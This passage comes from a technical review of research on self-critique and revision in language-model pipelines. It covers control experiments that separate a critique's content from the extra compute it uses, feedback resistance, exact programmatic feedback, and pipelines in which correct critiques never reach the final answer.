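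Choosing among several critiques takes extra computation, which could also be used for direct revision. When Saunders and colleagues sampled eight direct revisions of each answer and kept the one that the model rated least likely to contain a flaw, the results were competitive with revisions based on the selected critiques, and possibly better. They call their results somewhat noisy and conclude that critiques may not be competitive when both methods use the same amount of computation. The paper therefore supports the claim that good critiques improve revisions, but also that a pipeline might do better by using the same computation for something else.

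*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) finds that an explicit self-critique step improves revisions in most of the settings it tests, and attributes the improvement to the feedback itself and not just to a larger token budget. Comparing revisions with and without critiques isn't enough to establish this, because a critique adds both content and tokens. Separating their effects requires a comparison with critiques whose content has been removed.

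### Generic and shuffled critiques

Kim and colleagues ran the most complete set of these controls in August 2026. They had Qwen3-8B revise a fixed set of drafts for WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, under several conditions that differed only in the feedback. The revision prompt, sampling settings and evaluator stayed the same. The matched critiques came from a critic they had trained to help Qwen3-8B revise.

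| Feedback | Mean score | Gain over the draft |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct revision) | 73.30 | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 73.34 | 1.01 |
| Shuffled critique | 72.88 | 0.55 |
| Matched critique | 75.11 | 2.78 |

Rewriting the draft accounts for 0.97 of the 2.78 gain, adding vague criticism to the prompt for another 0.04, and the specific critique for the remaining 1.77. About a third of the improvement therefore needed no critique, but most of it depended on having the right critique for the draft. This is the clearest evidence so far that a critique's content can matter in open-ended writing.

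The shuffled critique did worse than no critique. One likely reason is that the reviser followed some of its advice, which was written for another text and made this one worse. If so, using the shuffled critique as a baseline slightly overstates the benefit of a matched critique. The matched critique's advantage is 2.23 over the shuffled critique and 1.81 over direct revision. Kim and colleagues sensibly report the margin over their strongest control, the generic critique.

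These figures come from one small reviser and an automatic evaluator, and the generic and shuffled controls apply only to the specially trained critic. With gpt-oss-120B, a much larger critic without that training, the gain was 1.49. That is 0.52 more than direct revision, less than a third of the trained critic's margin. Most pipelines also use a critic without special training, so the effect of their critiques is probably closer to this smaller one.

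*Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026) found no benefit from the content of error information in a study of small code models. The reviser received either information about errors in its failed programs or a placebo, which was a prompt with the same layout but no task-specific content. İşcan decided in advance that the error information had to beat both the placebo and an unaided attempt to count as evidence for content. On 40 tasks that the models had failed to solve before, with four attempts per condition, the prompts with real error information led to a program that passed the public tests on 10 tasks, compared with 12 for the placebo.

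İşcan also trained a model on the error information. This model solved 8 tasks, the same number as the untrained model, while a model trained on errors assigned to the wrong tasks solved 10.

İşcan notes that this doesn't prove that content and placebo are equivalent, and the sample is far too small to show that. If we treat the two prompt conditions as independent groups, 10 and 12 out of 40 are compatible with a true advantage for error information of up to about 15 percentage points, or a disadvantage of up to about 25. The models were also very small by current standards, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and may not have been able to use a correct diagnosis.

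The result fits a pattern in earlier work. İşcan lists several re-evaluations that attribute much of the reported gain from self-repair to the model's own capacity and to extra samples. One of them is *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of reasoning and planning by Stechly and colleagues.

A placebo needs to be about as long as the real critique. In an earlier experiment, *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the parts of a typical repair prompt, which combines the failed code, evidence from running it and an instruction to try again. İşcan could not attribute an effect to the code itself, because including it also made the prompt longer.

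Two conditions can also tie on the final score while doing different things to the answers. *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026) compares unfiltered arithmetic feedback, a filtered version and a generic review on 200 problems, of which the model had at first answered 124 correctly:

| Feedback | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Final number correct |
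|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5 | 3 | 126 |
| Filtered | 1 | 0 | 125 |
| Generic review | 2 | 1 | 125 |

The counts are too small to rank the three methods, but they show why fixes and breakages should be reported separately. They also show how an average can obscure the effect of a useful critique. Only 31 of the 76 wrong answers received any unfiltered feedback, and only 7 received any after filtering. The model had no feedback to follow on the rest, so even perfect feedback could not have changed the total much.

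### Altering the critique

Shuffling replaces the whole critique, so it can show that a matching critique helps, but not which part of it helps. A more precise test would alter one request in the critique and check whether the revision changes to match.

Researchers already use a similar test to see whether the reasoning a model writes before answering drives its answer. They alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes with it. *RFEval* (2026) has a model write a flawed line of reasoning, for instance one that judges a scientific paper while ignoring a crucial experiment. The flawed text must sound natural and stop just before the verdict, so that the model under test has to reach its own conclusion. If the verdict stays the same whatever the reasoning leads up to, the reasoning probably wasn't driving it.

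A reviser that doesn't act on an altered critique may be ignoring critiques in general, or it may have sensibly rejected a bad request. The same ambiguity arises in the cases examined in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), where a model reaches the right answer even though someone has inserted an error into its reasoning. The model may have ignored the reasoning, or it may have noticed the error and corrected for it. To avoid this ambiguity in tests of critiques, the altered request should be as reasonable as the original.

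The notice to tenants about a water shut-off is again the example, and the numbers are invented. Two versions of the critique are identical except for the requested addition. In the first, it is a sentence telling tenants to fill containers beforehand; in the second, it is a sentence telling them to run the taps for a minute afterwards. The reviser writes 100 revisions with each. If the advice about containers appears in 90 revisions under the first critique and 60 under the second, the request raised its frequency by 30 percentage points, and 60 of those 90 revisions would probably have included it anyway. Counting the advice about taps gives a second estimate of a request's effect from the same 200 revisions.

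Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design, but none of those below changes a single request while keeping the rest of the critique fixed.

Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested whether wrong feedback led to worse revisions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered training questions using a prompt such as "Answer the given multiple choice question," compared its answers with an answer key, and rewrote the prompt in response. In some runs, the researchers replaced the key with false answers. If the content of the feedback were guiding the revisions, these runs should have produced worse prompts. The researchers found no significant drop in accuracy on any of the three datasets, which covered science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic with made-up operators.

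The other conditions suggest why false feedback helped about as much as true feedback. Asking the model just to improve the prompt, without seeing any questions, helped on the science questions and the arithmetic. Feedback did better than this on the logic puzzles and the arithmetic. Whether the feedback is true or false, the reviser sees real questions and its own attempts at them. Melcer and colleagues think that most of the benefit comes from general advice, such as reasoning step by step or avoiding "unknown" as an answer, which a model can work out without a correct answer key.

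The experiment's main comparisons had about a 79% chance of detecting a large effect, so they could easily have missed a moderate one. The experiment also measured how well the revised prompts worked, not whether the false answers changed their wording. A reviser could have followed the false feedback without making the prompts much worse.

He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, varies which fault the reviser learns about. The first part of the study uses the public logs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which a coding agent repeatedly modifies its own program. In most steps the system picks one of the agent's failed tasks at random, a reasoning model reads the log of that failure and proposes an improvement, and a coding agent carries out the proposal. Because the choice is random, a simple comparison shows whether the failure shaped the modification:

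d = Y(e) − mean of Y over the other failures

Here e is the chosen failure, the one shown to the reasoning model, and Y is 1 if the modified agent succeeds on a task and 0 if it fails. If the feedback directs the repair, d should average above zero. Across 145 modifications, the agents fixed the chosen failure 12 times, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The repair rate was 8.3% for the chosen failures and 11.6% for the others, a difference that chance could easily produce.

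That system's design partly explains this. Its instructions call for an improvement that isn't specific to the failed task, and the coding agent that implements it never sees the failure. Early in one run, three unrelated failures led to the same proposal, a better way to edit part of a file. He also points out that d is zero for a change that helps equally with every failure, so the feedback may have been useful without being directed.

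In the second part of the study, He had small open models revise their own instructions after seeing either the target failure or a different failure from the same category. This is like a shuffled-critique test, but stricter, because the replacement feedback is about a similar problem. For Qwen3-4B, seeing the target failure raised the repair rate by 20 percentage points. For Phi-4-mini, the increase was 7 points and not statistically significant. Repairing the target failure did not reliably improve accuracy on new questions, so a revision can respond to its feedback without improving performance more generally.

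*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) varies what a critique is about while keeping its level of detail constant. The task is causal reasoning, and the process that generates the critiques has no access to the correct labels. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 55.9% of its errors after a critique of its causal reasoning and 34.5% after an equally detailed critique about other matters. The newer GPT-5.2 showed no detectable difference, and any structured critique worked.

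Another part of the same experiment separates the critique from the news that the answer is wrong:

| Feedback | GPT-4 Turbo: errors corrected | GPT-4 Turbo: right answers changed | GPT-5.2: errors corrected | GPT-5.2: right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Incorrect", no critique | 81.8% | 30.6% | 84.5% | 30.0% |
| "Incorrect", with critique | 89.4% | 6.1% | 92.6% | 14.3% |

Most of the corrections came from the verdict alone, and the critique added about 8 points. The critique helped more by keeping the models from abandoning right answers. Each condition tested only about 49 right answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the number GPT-4 Turbo abandoned fell from roughly 15 to 3. An operator who tested a critique only on faulty drafts would miss this benefit.

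### How much the critique tells the reviser

Two studies vary how much information the feedback contains. Yen and colleagues looked at the grading requirements that a first attempt failed, and calculated what share of them the best later attempt met. They did this for five models on 30 tasks each from the specialist-knowledge benchmark CLBench DKR:

| What the reviser received | Failed requirements repaired |
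|---|---|
| Nothing (independent retries) | 36.5% |
| Earlier answers and the news that they failed | 34.4% |
| A critique from a critic that had not seen the grading rubric | 36.8% |
| A critique from a critic that had seen the rubric | 73.8% |

In the first row, models answered again with no memory of the draft, and the best of their later attempts repaired over a third of the failed requirements. Critiques written without the rubric did no better, repairing 37%, even though they discussed the actual answer. Comparing revisions only with the draft could therefore be misleading, because it would credit the critiques with all of those repairs.

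The last row is strong evidence that the content of a critique can matter. But a critic that has seen the rubric can pass on the grader's requirements, including ones that no reader of the task would guess, such as the requirement that the strength coach's refusal cite the user's gender. A reviser that meets such a requirement after reading the critique has certainly used the critique. That doesn't mean an operator without a rubric can expect a similar improvement.

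Some models improve on some tasks when told only that their previous attempt failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 17 to 26 percentage points more of the coding tasks when it was told that its previous code had failed than when it made the same number of independent attempts. Yen and colleagues attribute this to its ability to work out on its own why the code failed. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 Coder Flash changed by at most 3.3 points on the same tasks, and on DKR the average benefit across six models was 1 point.

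Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied the feedback on their planted errors in a similar way. Some of it explained the fix, some only identified the problem, and some was just the word "Wrong."

| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

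The two middle rows come from a smaller sample, so small differences between rows may not be real. Still, the rates rise with every step for both models, a pattern that a second attempt or the mere presence of criticism seems unlikely to produce. For Qwen3-8B, more than half of the total benefit came from details beyond the statement that something was wrong, and the largest increase came when the critique explained the fix instead of only identifying the error.

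A bare verdict helped here but not in DKR, perhaps because the problems in DKR answers were harder to identify. Each faulty answer in the user-feedback study contained one planted error that a careful reader could often spot. A failed DKR answer might be missing several requirements, some of which are hard to guess from the task.

### When the judge prefers the revision without feedback

The results discussed so far from the user-feedback study favour feedback, but another of its results, about second attempts, seems to count against it.

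Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected cases in which Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the planted error with feedback but not without it. They took the failed revisions, which still contained the error, and had the model revise them again, either with the feedback or without. Then a judge model compared the results in pairs:

| The second revision with feedback, compared with | Prefers feedback | Prefers the other | Tie |
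|---|---|---|---|
| The first revision without feedback | 51.0% | 37.6% | 11.8% |
| A second revision without feedback | 28.9% | 57.3% | 13.7% |

Two revisions with feedback beat one revision without it, but lose by a wide margin to two revisions without it. Taken at face value, this means that the extra revision produced the improvement and the feedback made the results worse.

But the table shows the judge's preferences, and many of the preferred answers still contained the planted error. In 123 cases, the second revision with feedback fixed the error and the second revision without feedback did not. The judge chose the corrected answer in only 34.2% of these cases. Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards polished style. A model with no particular fault to fix tends to improve the tone, layout and structure, so two rounds of revision produce a more polished answer that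 is still wrong.

When the judge compared the original good answers with copies that differed in little but a planted error, it chose the originals at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. It went wrong when the two answers also differed in style, as two revisions nearly always do.

The pattern also appeared in real conversations. Gemini 3 Flash addressed the user's complaint in 89% of cases with feedback and 70% without, yet the judge preferred the revision without feedback 55.4% to 32.5%. Some of these preferences may be reasonable, because if both revisions resolve the complaint, the one that also improves other things may be better. Nobody checked the preferences by hand, since the annotators found the answers too long and too varied to compare reliably. The study does establish that feedback increased targeted improvement, but its effect on overall quality is still unknown.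 A judge's preference is a poor measure of that effect when the important difference is one small error.

### Why the results differ

Critiques probably help when they contain information the reviser couldn't easily have produced. A critic that has seen the rubric has such information, and so does a user who knows the right answer. The critiques in *Constitutional AI* came from the same model that wrote the revisions, and in Yen and colleagues' study, the critics without the rubric had no extra information about the grading. Neither kind of critique clearly beat an attempt without critiques, except with small models in *Constitutional AI*.

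Outside judgment was also involved in the two results that look like exceptions. The trained critic in Kim and colleagues' study was no bigger than its reviser and saw only the prompt and the draft, but a larger model had scored the critic's work during training. Saunders and colleagues' models criticised their own summaries, but had learned from human labels which critiques to select. This reading is an inference across studies with different tasks and models. A direct test would hold the critic, the length and the format constant and vary only the information the critic receives. The comparison of critics with and without the rubric is the closest to such a test so far.

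A critique also has less to add when direct revision already works well. If direct revision fixes 86% of the faults, even a perfect critique can add only 14 points. This could account for much of the difference between large and small models in both *Constitutional AI* and the user-feedback study. The weakest models don't fit this pattern. Saunders and colleagues' smallest models gained nothing from either kind of revision, and İşcan's code models may have been too weak to act on a diagnosis. A critique seems to help most when the reviser can fix a fault but can't find it alone.

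Some of these studies measure targeted improvement and others measure overall gain. An operator who runs these controls should record both and include some drafts that are already right.

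## Telling a faulty critique from a reviser that does not follow it

When a critique does no better than its control, the critique may have been wrong, or the reviser may not have followed a sound one. These faults need different fixes, as in the geometry problem and the side-hustle adviser cases.

The way to separate them is to give the reviser a critique that is certain to be correct and complete, keep everything else the same, and count the failures that remain. Suppose F(c) is the failure rate with the pipeline's own critiques and F(c*) is the failure rate with correct and complete ones. Then

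F(c) = [F(c) − F(c*)] + F(c*)

The bracket is the share of failures that better critiques would remove. Even the best critic could not remove the last term, so it belongs to the reviser's side of the pipeline. Failures on that side can occur because the reviser does not follow instructions, because it attempts the right change but lacks the skill to make it, because the pipeline does not carry a correct critique into the next answer, or because rewriting cannot meet the request.

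### Early attempts to assign blame

The word-removal test first appeared in 2022, in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, and it already had this design. A program generated the sentence, the list of offensive words to delete and the correct result, so the request was never at fault. The share of exactly correct revisions depended heavily on the size of the model:

| Approximate size (parameters) | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
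|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% | 2.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% | 35.6% |

The smaller models rarely followed the request, and even the largest failed more than 60% of the time. At the largest size, InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did no better than plain GPT-3. The critique could not be wrong, so all of these failures came from the reviser.

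In 2023, Madaan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Self-Refine. They read 70 cases from mathematics and code optimisation, half of them failures, to find which step had gone wrong. In 33% of the failures the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it suggested an unsuitable fix. The reviser applied good feedback badly in only 6%, or about two of the 35 failures. In a third of the successful cases, the reviser fixed the problem even though the feedback was partly wrong.

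Differences between the critics explain most of this disagreement. In Self-Refine, the model critiqued its own mistakes without access to the right answer. If the critic is usually wrong about what to fix, the reviser rarely gets a good critique to misapply. The 6% figure therefore fairly describes where that pipeline failed, but it is poor evidence that the model would follow good critiques.

### Guided and unguided revision

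*RefineBench* tests the same models on unguided revision, where the model must decide for itself what to improve, and guided revision, where it is told which checklist items its answer failed. Without guidance, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 31% and gained less than two points from repeated revision, and DeepSeek-R1 gained nothing. With guidance, the strong commercial models and the largest open ones produced nearly perfect answers within five turns. These models could evidently make most of the changes but could not work out which ones were needed.

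The user-feedback study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues allows a similar comparison with complaints from real conversations, and Yen and colleagues' critics with and without the grading rubric allow another. Splitting the failures as in the formula above gives:

| Revisers | Failures without the informed critique | Removed by the informed critique | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, real complaints (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 30% | 19 points | 11% |
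| Qwen3-8B, real complaints (Don-Yehiya and colleagues) | 74% | 27 points | 47% |
| Five models, specialist tasks (Yen and colleagues) | 63% | 37 points | 26% |

Gemini 3 Flash's main difficulty was finding the fault. Qwen3-8B left almost half of the complaints unresolved even after reading them. But the last column gives only an upper limit on the share of failures caused by the reviser, because users' complaints are often vague and a critic that has seen a rubric can still explain it badly. Measuring that share more precisely requires more complete feedback.

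### A critic that has the right answer

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic the correct answer. A solver, their term for the reviser, attempts a question. If the attempt is wrong, the critic, a separate model (GPT-4.1 mini), compares it with the correct answer and, where one exists, a worked solution. The critic then writes a critique without revealing the answer, and a filter masks any answer that slips through. The solver tries again with all its earlier attempts and critiques in the prompt, for up to ten rounds.

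In the paper's example, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 on one day and 2 on the next. The solver correctly gets 35 after the first day, then subtracts the 2 from 58. The critique is that the solver should subtract from 35 instead, and it does so in its next attempt.

Accuracy usually rises quickly for two to four rounds of feedback and revision, then levels off below the target, which is the accuracy of an ideal solver that made full use of the feedback. The best solvers stopped 15 to 25 points short of the target on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. All five solvers, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, levelled off below the target on all nine tasks.

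Jiang and colleagues then asked why the remaining questions were still wrong. A model, o4-mini, read each full run and put the failure in one of three categories. For Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, the strongest solver, the results were:

| Task | Solver did not take in clear, accurate feedback | Feedback was faulty | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (questions from many subjects) | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
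| TriviaQA (trivia) | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| GPQA | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two people labelled 50 errors from each task and agreed with o4-mini's labels 96% of the time. So feedback resistance, the paper's name for the first category, explains most of the persistent errors.

This finding is narrow because the percentages cover only questions still unsolved after ten rounds, and on some tasks there were few. AIME 2024 has 30 questions in total, and the GPQA percentages are consistent with as few as seven failures. The solvers also made good use of most critiques. Llama 4 Maverick reached 96.5% on GPQA with the informed critic, 10.6 points higher than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

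Some of the failures may also come from the difficulty of the task rather than "resistance" to the critique. In one task, solvers multiply five-digit numbers under the rules of base 16, and none scored above 20% after ten rounds. A critique can identify the wrong step, but the solver still has to do the arithmetic in an unfamiliar system and can make a new error even after accepting every correction.

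The multiple-choice questions are better evidence that the solver does not follow the critique. MMLU questions have four options, so a solver that ruled out each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt. The models often went back to the same one or two options instead. When Jiang and colleagues sampled 25 answers per round and discarded any that the solver had already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the target.

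### Confidence and resistance

The first version of *Feedback Friction* ruled out overconfidence as a cause of the resistance. The second version, from September 2025, used a different measure of confidence and found that it predicts resistance.

The measure is semantic entropy, which is the spread of a model's answers when answers with the same meaning count as one. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses to the same prompt and grouped them by final answer. If pᵢ is the estimated probability of group i, then

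H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

If all 50 responses agree, H is 0. If they split evenly between two answers, H is about 0.69 (using natural logarithms). Low entropy means the model is confident, whether or not it is right.

They compared H with the share of the possible improvement that the solver achieved:

improvement rate = (final accuracy − initial accuracy) / (1 − initial accuracy)

The rate was close to zero where entropy was lowest and between 0.4 and 0.8 where it was high. A solver that kept giving the same answer seldom changed it, while one whose answers varied often ended up with the right one.

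The result is useful for prediction but weaker as an explanation. The paper defines the prompt for the 50 responses to include the previous answer and the feedback. A solver that reads a critique and then gives the same wrong answer 50 times has low entropy because it did not follow the critique, so the measure partly overlaps with what it is meant to predict. Entropy measured before the solver saw any feedback would be a cleaner test. Jiang and colleagues say they have no definitive account of the mechanism. They found no consistent link with how familiar the subject was, and little with how many reasoning steps the question needed.

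Asking the solver whether it will follow the critique does not help. More than 95% of the time, the solvers' output stated that they understood the feedback, and more than 96% of the time it stated that they would update their view, but they still failed.

### Feedback from a program

In *Feedback Friction*, faulty critiques still account for more than a quarter of the persistent errors on two of the four tasks. If a program can check every requirement, it can rule out faulty critiques by producing exact feedback, which is a correct and complete list of the remaining faults. In September 2026, a different team, Jiang, Liu and colleagues, used exact feedback to test 19 models in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*.

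They assembled 480 tasks from existing datasets for each of three families of constraints:

- Exact length: the text has exactly N words, where N is between 10 and 500, and keeps three to five given words or phrases.
- Lexical: given words appear somewhere in the text, in given positions, or at the ends of given sentences.
- Compositional: the text has a set number of sentences, and these avoid forbidden words or each stay within a range of lengths.

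After each failed attempt, the program reports every remaining violation. It gives the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing phrases. If a revision breaks a requirement that the draft had met, the next report includes it. The program judges success by the same rules, so a revision cannot fail on a hidden standard. Each model gets up to eight revisions.

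The table gives the percentage of tasks that seven of the models had completed with their first draft and after the last revision:

| Model | Exact length | Lexical | Compositional | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2 → 99.6 | 71.9 → 99.8 | 96.5 → 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3 → 99.0 | 52.9 → 98.8 | 98.5 → 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.7 → 96.2 | 51.3 → 82.3 | 96.9 → 99.8 | 92.8 |
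| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 → 79.4 | 33.3 → 50.8 | 71.3 → 97.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 2.9 → 43.0 | 47.3 → 65.4 | 91.9 → 98.5 | 69.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.3 → 15.6 | 28.3 → 43.3 | 40.6 → 70.6 | 43.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2 → 1.5 | 22.7 → 24.2 | 26.0 → 26.5 | 17.4 |

Given feedback of the same quality, the 19 models have mean success rates from 17.4% to 99.8%. The two strongest nearly always succeed, so failure to follow correct, countable requests is no longer a general property of language models, as it seemed to be in 2022. Size has also become a poor predictor of success. Llama 3.1 8B has a higher mean than Llama 3.1 70B, which scores 72.6%, although the larger model does better on exact length.

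Even the best models needed several rounds of revision. After one revision, GPT-5.6 Sol had met the required length on 32.4% of the exact-length tasks and Claude Opus 5 on 42.4%. A pipeline that allows only one revision would record a failure on most of these tasks, even with a perfect critique and an excellent reviser.

The final scores also count drafts that were correct before revision. GLM-5.2 scored 58.8% on the lexical tasks after revision, but 46.7% of its first drafts were already correct. Its revisions repaired (58.8 − 46.7) / (100 − 46.7), or 23%, of the drafts that needed repair. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 5 repaired 97%. This repair rate gives operators a better way to compare revisers than the final score.

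### The same draft for every reviser

A model whose drafts start closer to the target has an easier job. To remove that advantage, Jiang and colleagues gave different revisers identical drafts for 240 of the exact-length tasks. Each row below is one set of drafts:

| Drafts written by | Success when Llama 3.1 8B revised | Success when another model revised |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 33.8%; Qwen3 14B: 17.1%; GLM-4 9B: 12.9% |
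| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | Qwen3 14B: 15.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.2% | Gemma 2 9B: 25.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 85.4% | GLM-4 9B: 8.3% |

Llama's lead ranges from 42.5 to 77.1 points. The task, the draft and the feedback rules were the same within each row, so the differences come from the revisers. This comparison isolates the reviser more clearly than any of the other studies. An operator can easily copy the design by saving a set of drafts with trustworthy critiques and running each candidate reviser on them.

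### What revisers do with a number

Word counts allow a direct comparison between what the feedback requested and what the reviser did. If W(y) is the number of words in a text y, N is the target and yₜ is the text after t revisions, then

error: dₜ = W(yₜ) − N

requested change: c = −dₜ

actual change: aₜ = W(yₜ₊₁) − W(yₜ)

new error: dₜ₊₁ = dₜ + aₜ

A perfect correction has aₜ = c. In an under-correction, the change goes in the right direction but stops short.

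A reviser that consistently under-corrects can still reach the target, but slowly. As an invented example, take a target of 150 words and a draft of 110. The error is −40, so the feedback is to add 40 words. The reviser adds 24, which is 60% of the requested number, and the new error is −40 + 24 = −16. If it keeps adding about 60% of the requested number, it adds 10 words, then 4, then 1, then 1, and reaches 150 on the fifth revision.

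Suppose a reviser makes no net change in response to small requests. If its first revision left the text 16 words short, the text would stay 16 words short for the rest of the run, even though the program would request 16 more words each time. Qwen3 30B-A3B, one of the tested models, comes close to this behavior. Jiang and colleagues took fixed texts, varied only the target, and recorded a single revision for each request. The model's median change was zero for every request they tried between deleting 10 words and adding 20.

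The same experiment helps explain the gap between Llama and Qwen models of equal size. Llama 3.1 8B changed the length in the right direction about 90% of the time, compared with 47% for Qwen3 8B, which left the word count unchanged in half of its revisions.

Qwen3 8B seems to have registered the request. A simple classifier, given only the model's internal activations from just before it began to write, could tell with 88% accuracy whether the text was too long or too short. The activations therefore contained this information, but this does not prove that the model used it when writing.

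The prompt's format also affects how often a reviser succeeds. On a sample of 60 exact-length tasks, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 83%, 65% or 77% of the time depending on how the prompt laid out the feedback. On the full set, it succeeded 79.0% of the time with its own chat format and 47.7% with a plain-text format. A reviser that seems to ignore its critiques may just be getting them in a format it handles badly, which is easy to check before replacing the model.

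### Runs that repeat themselves

At least one revision exactly copied an earlier attempt in 85% of failed runs on exact-length tasks, 79% on lexical tasks and 90% on compositional tasks. Runs that had repeated themselves by the fourth revision were much less likely to succeed later. More rounds rarely helped such runs. When Jiang and colleagues extended 144 failed runs to as many as 32 revisions, 12 succeeded, 10 of them from Llama 3.1 8B.

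One possible cause of repeated attempts is that the model copies earlier ones in its prompt. Researchers tested this by removing the earlier rounds from runs that had begun to repeat, leaving the task, the current draft and its feedback. The share of next attempts that were new rose by 42 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and 49 for GLM-4 9B. The number of runs that eventually succeeded rose only from 9 to 18 of 83 for Llama and from 4 to 10 of 120 for GLM. In the other two model families, clearing the history sometimes made repetition more likely. It is reasonable to try clearing the history on a stuck run, but most of these runs still failed.

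All of these tasks have requirements that a program can count, and the study did not measure the quality of the revised texts. No program can write a complete list of faults for a request such as "make the ending less abrupt". For prose, the nearest substitute is a set of critiques that people have carefully checked, but the checkers' mistakes will cause some of the remaining failures.

### Correct critiques that never reach the answer

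A capable reviser can still leave an answer unchanged after a correct critique if the pipeline lets it ignore the critique. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising several copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. In the pipeline design, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back with advice. In the discussion design, three peers work on one shared answer, and all three must approve it before submission.

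| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques after which the answer changed | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate after useful critiques | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Correct answers kept after a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
| Problems solved in the end | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The pipeline had a more reliable critic than the other design but solved fewer problems. In one run, the critic supplied a corrected final answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. The critic was not at fault, and both designs used the same model as the reviser.

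The second row needs careful interpretation because it counts any change to the answer, including changes that did not follow the critique. The discussion design also forces more changes, because a peer who objects can block submission. The fourth row shows that a design that makes good critiques hard to ignore also makes bad ones hard to ignore.

Unused critiques also explain only part of the gap. Among problems with a wrong first answer, the pipeline repaired 11.0%, tried and failed on 40.2%, and neglected the available critique on 48.8%. The discussion repaired 25.7%, tried and failed on 48.1%, and neglected the critique on 26.2%. So when the pipeline did attempt a repair, it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 35% for the discussion. If it had attempted repairs as often as the discussion did, at its own rate of success, it would have repaired about 16% of these problems. That closes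 a third of the gap. (The calculation assumes that the two sets of wrong answers were equally hard to repair, which may not be true.)

Yang and colleagues then changed how the critique reached the executor. In one version, the executor had to acknowledge the critique explicitly. This backfired. Useful critiques changed the answer only 17.5% of the time, and the share of problems solved fell to 82.5%. The executor could follow the new instruction just by writing an acknowledgement, much as the solvers in *Feedback Friction* wrote that they would update and then did not.

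Another version put the reviewer's advice directly into the text the executor was working from. The pipeline then solved 86.3% of the problems, slightly more than the original. But useful critiques changed the answer 22.7% of the time, more often than with forced acknowledgement but less often than in the original (33.6%). The small improvement therefore probably did not come from acting on more critiques. Yang and colleagues present these variants only as directional evidence.

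The contrast between the two designs also appeared in a smaller run with another model, Gemma 3 27B. The pipeline's reviewer was again more precise, but its useful critiques changed the answer 9.2% of the time, compared with 74.2% in the discussion. An operator can check for this fault by logging whether the next answer changed after each critique later confirmed as correct. If the reviser acts on a critique when tested alone but not inside the pipeline, the problem is in the pipeline.

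### Requests that rewriting cannot meet

Some correct critiques require more than a revision can provide. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that revises machine-learning papers in response to reviews. It can edit the code, run new experiments and rewrite the text. They ran it for five rounds on 30 papers submitted to the ICLR conference, 25 of which had been rejected.

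The agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in execution (85%), such as missing baselines, thin evidence and unclear writing. It resolved 2 of 18 weaknesses in the idea itself (11%), such as a lack of novelty. With only 18 cases, the true rate for ideas could be from about 1% to 35%, but even 35% is far below the rate for execution.

At least 14 of the AI reviewer's objections seem to have been sound, although the low figure might suggest that it was inventing them. Vats and colleagues checked the 17 objections about ideas that remained in the final reviews. Fourteen of them cited specific earlier work, 23 papers in all. All 23 exist, and on a manual reading each supported the objection that cited it.

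The agent is also hard to blame, because its instructions kept the paper's central contribution fixed. If meeting an objection would have required a different contribution, the agent had to record the objection as unresolved. The 11% therefore partly reflects this rule and does not measure how well an agent would do if it were free to change the idea. But most pipelines have a similar rule. A reviser that may not change the topic, facts or length of an answer will rightly leave some sound requests undone. Counting those as failures to follow the critique makes the reviser look worse than it is, so they need a separate mark, and someone with the authority to change the fixed part has to deal with them.

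### Attachment to one's own draft

In many pipelines, the model that wrote the draft also revises it. Models tend to favour their own text when judging quality, and this bias could make a reviser reject good corrections to its own work. In June 2026, Guey and Bougault tested this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*.

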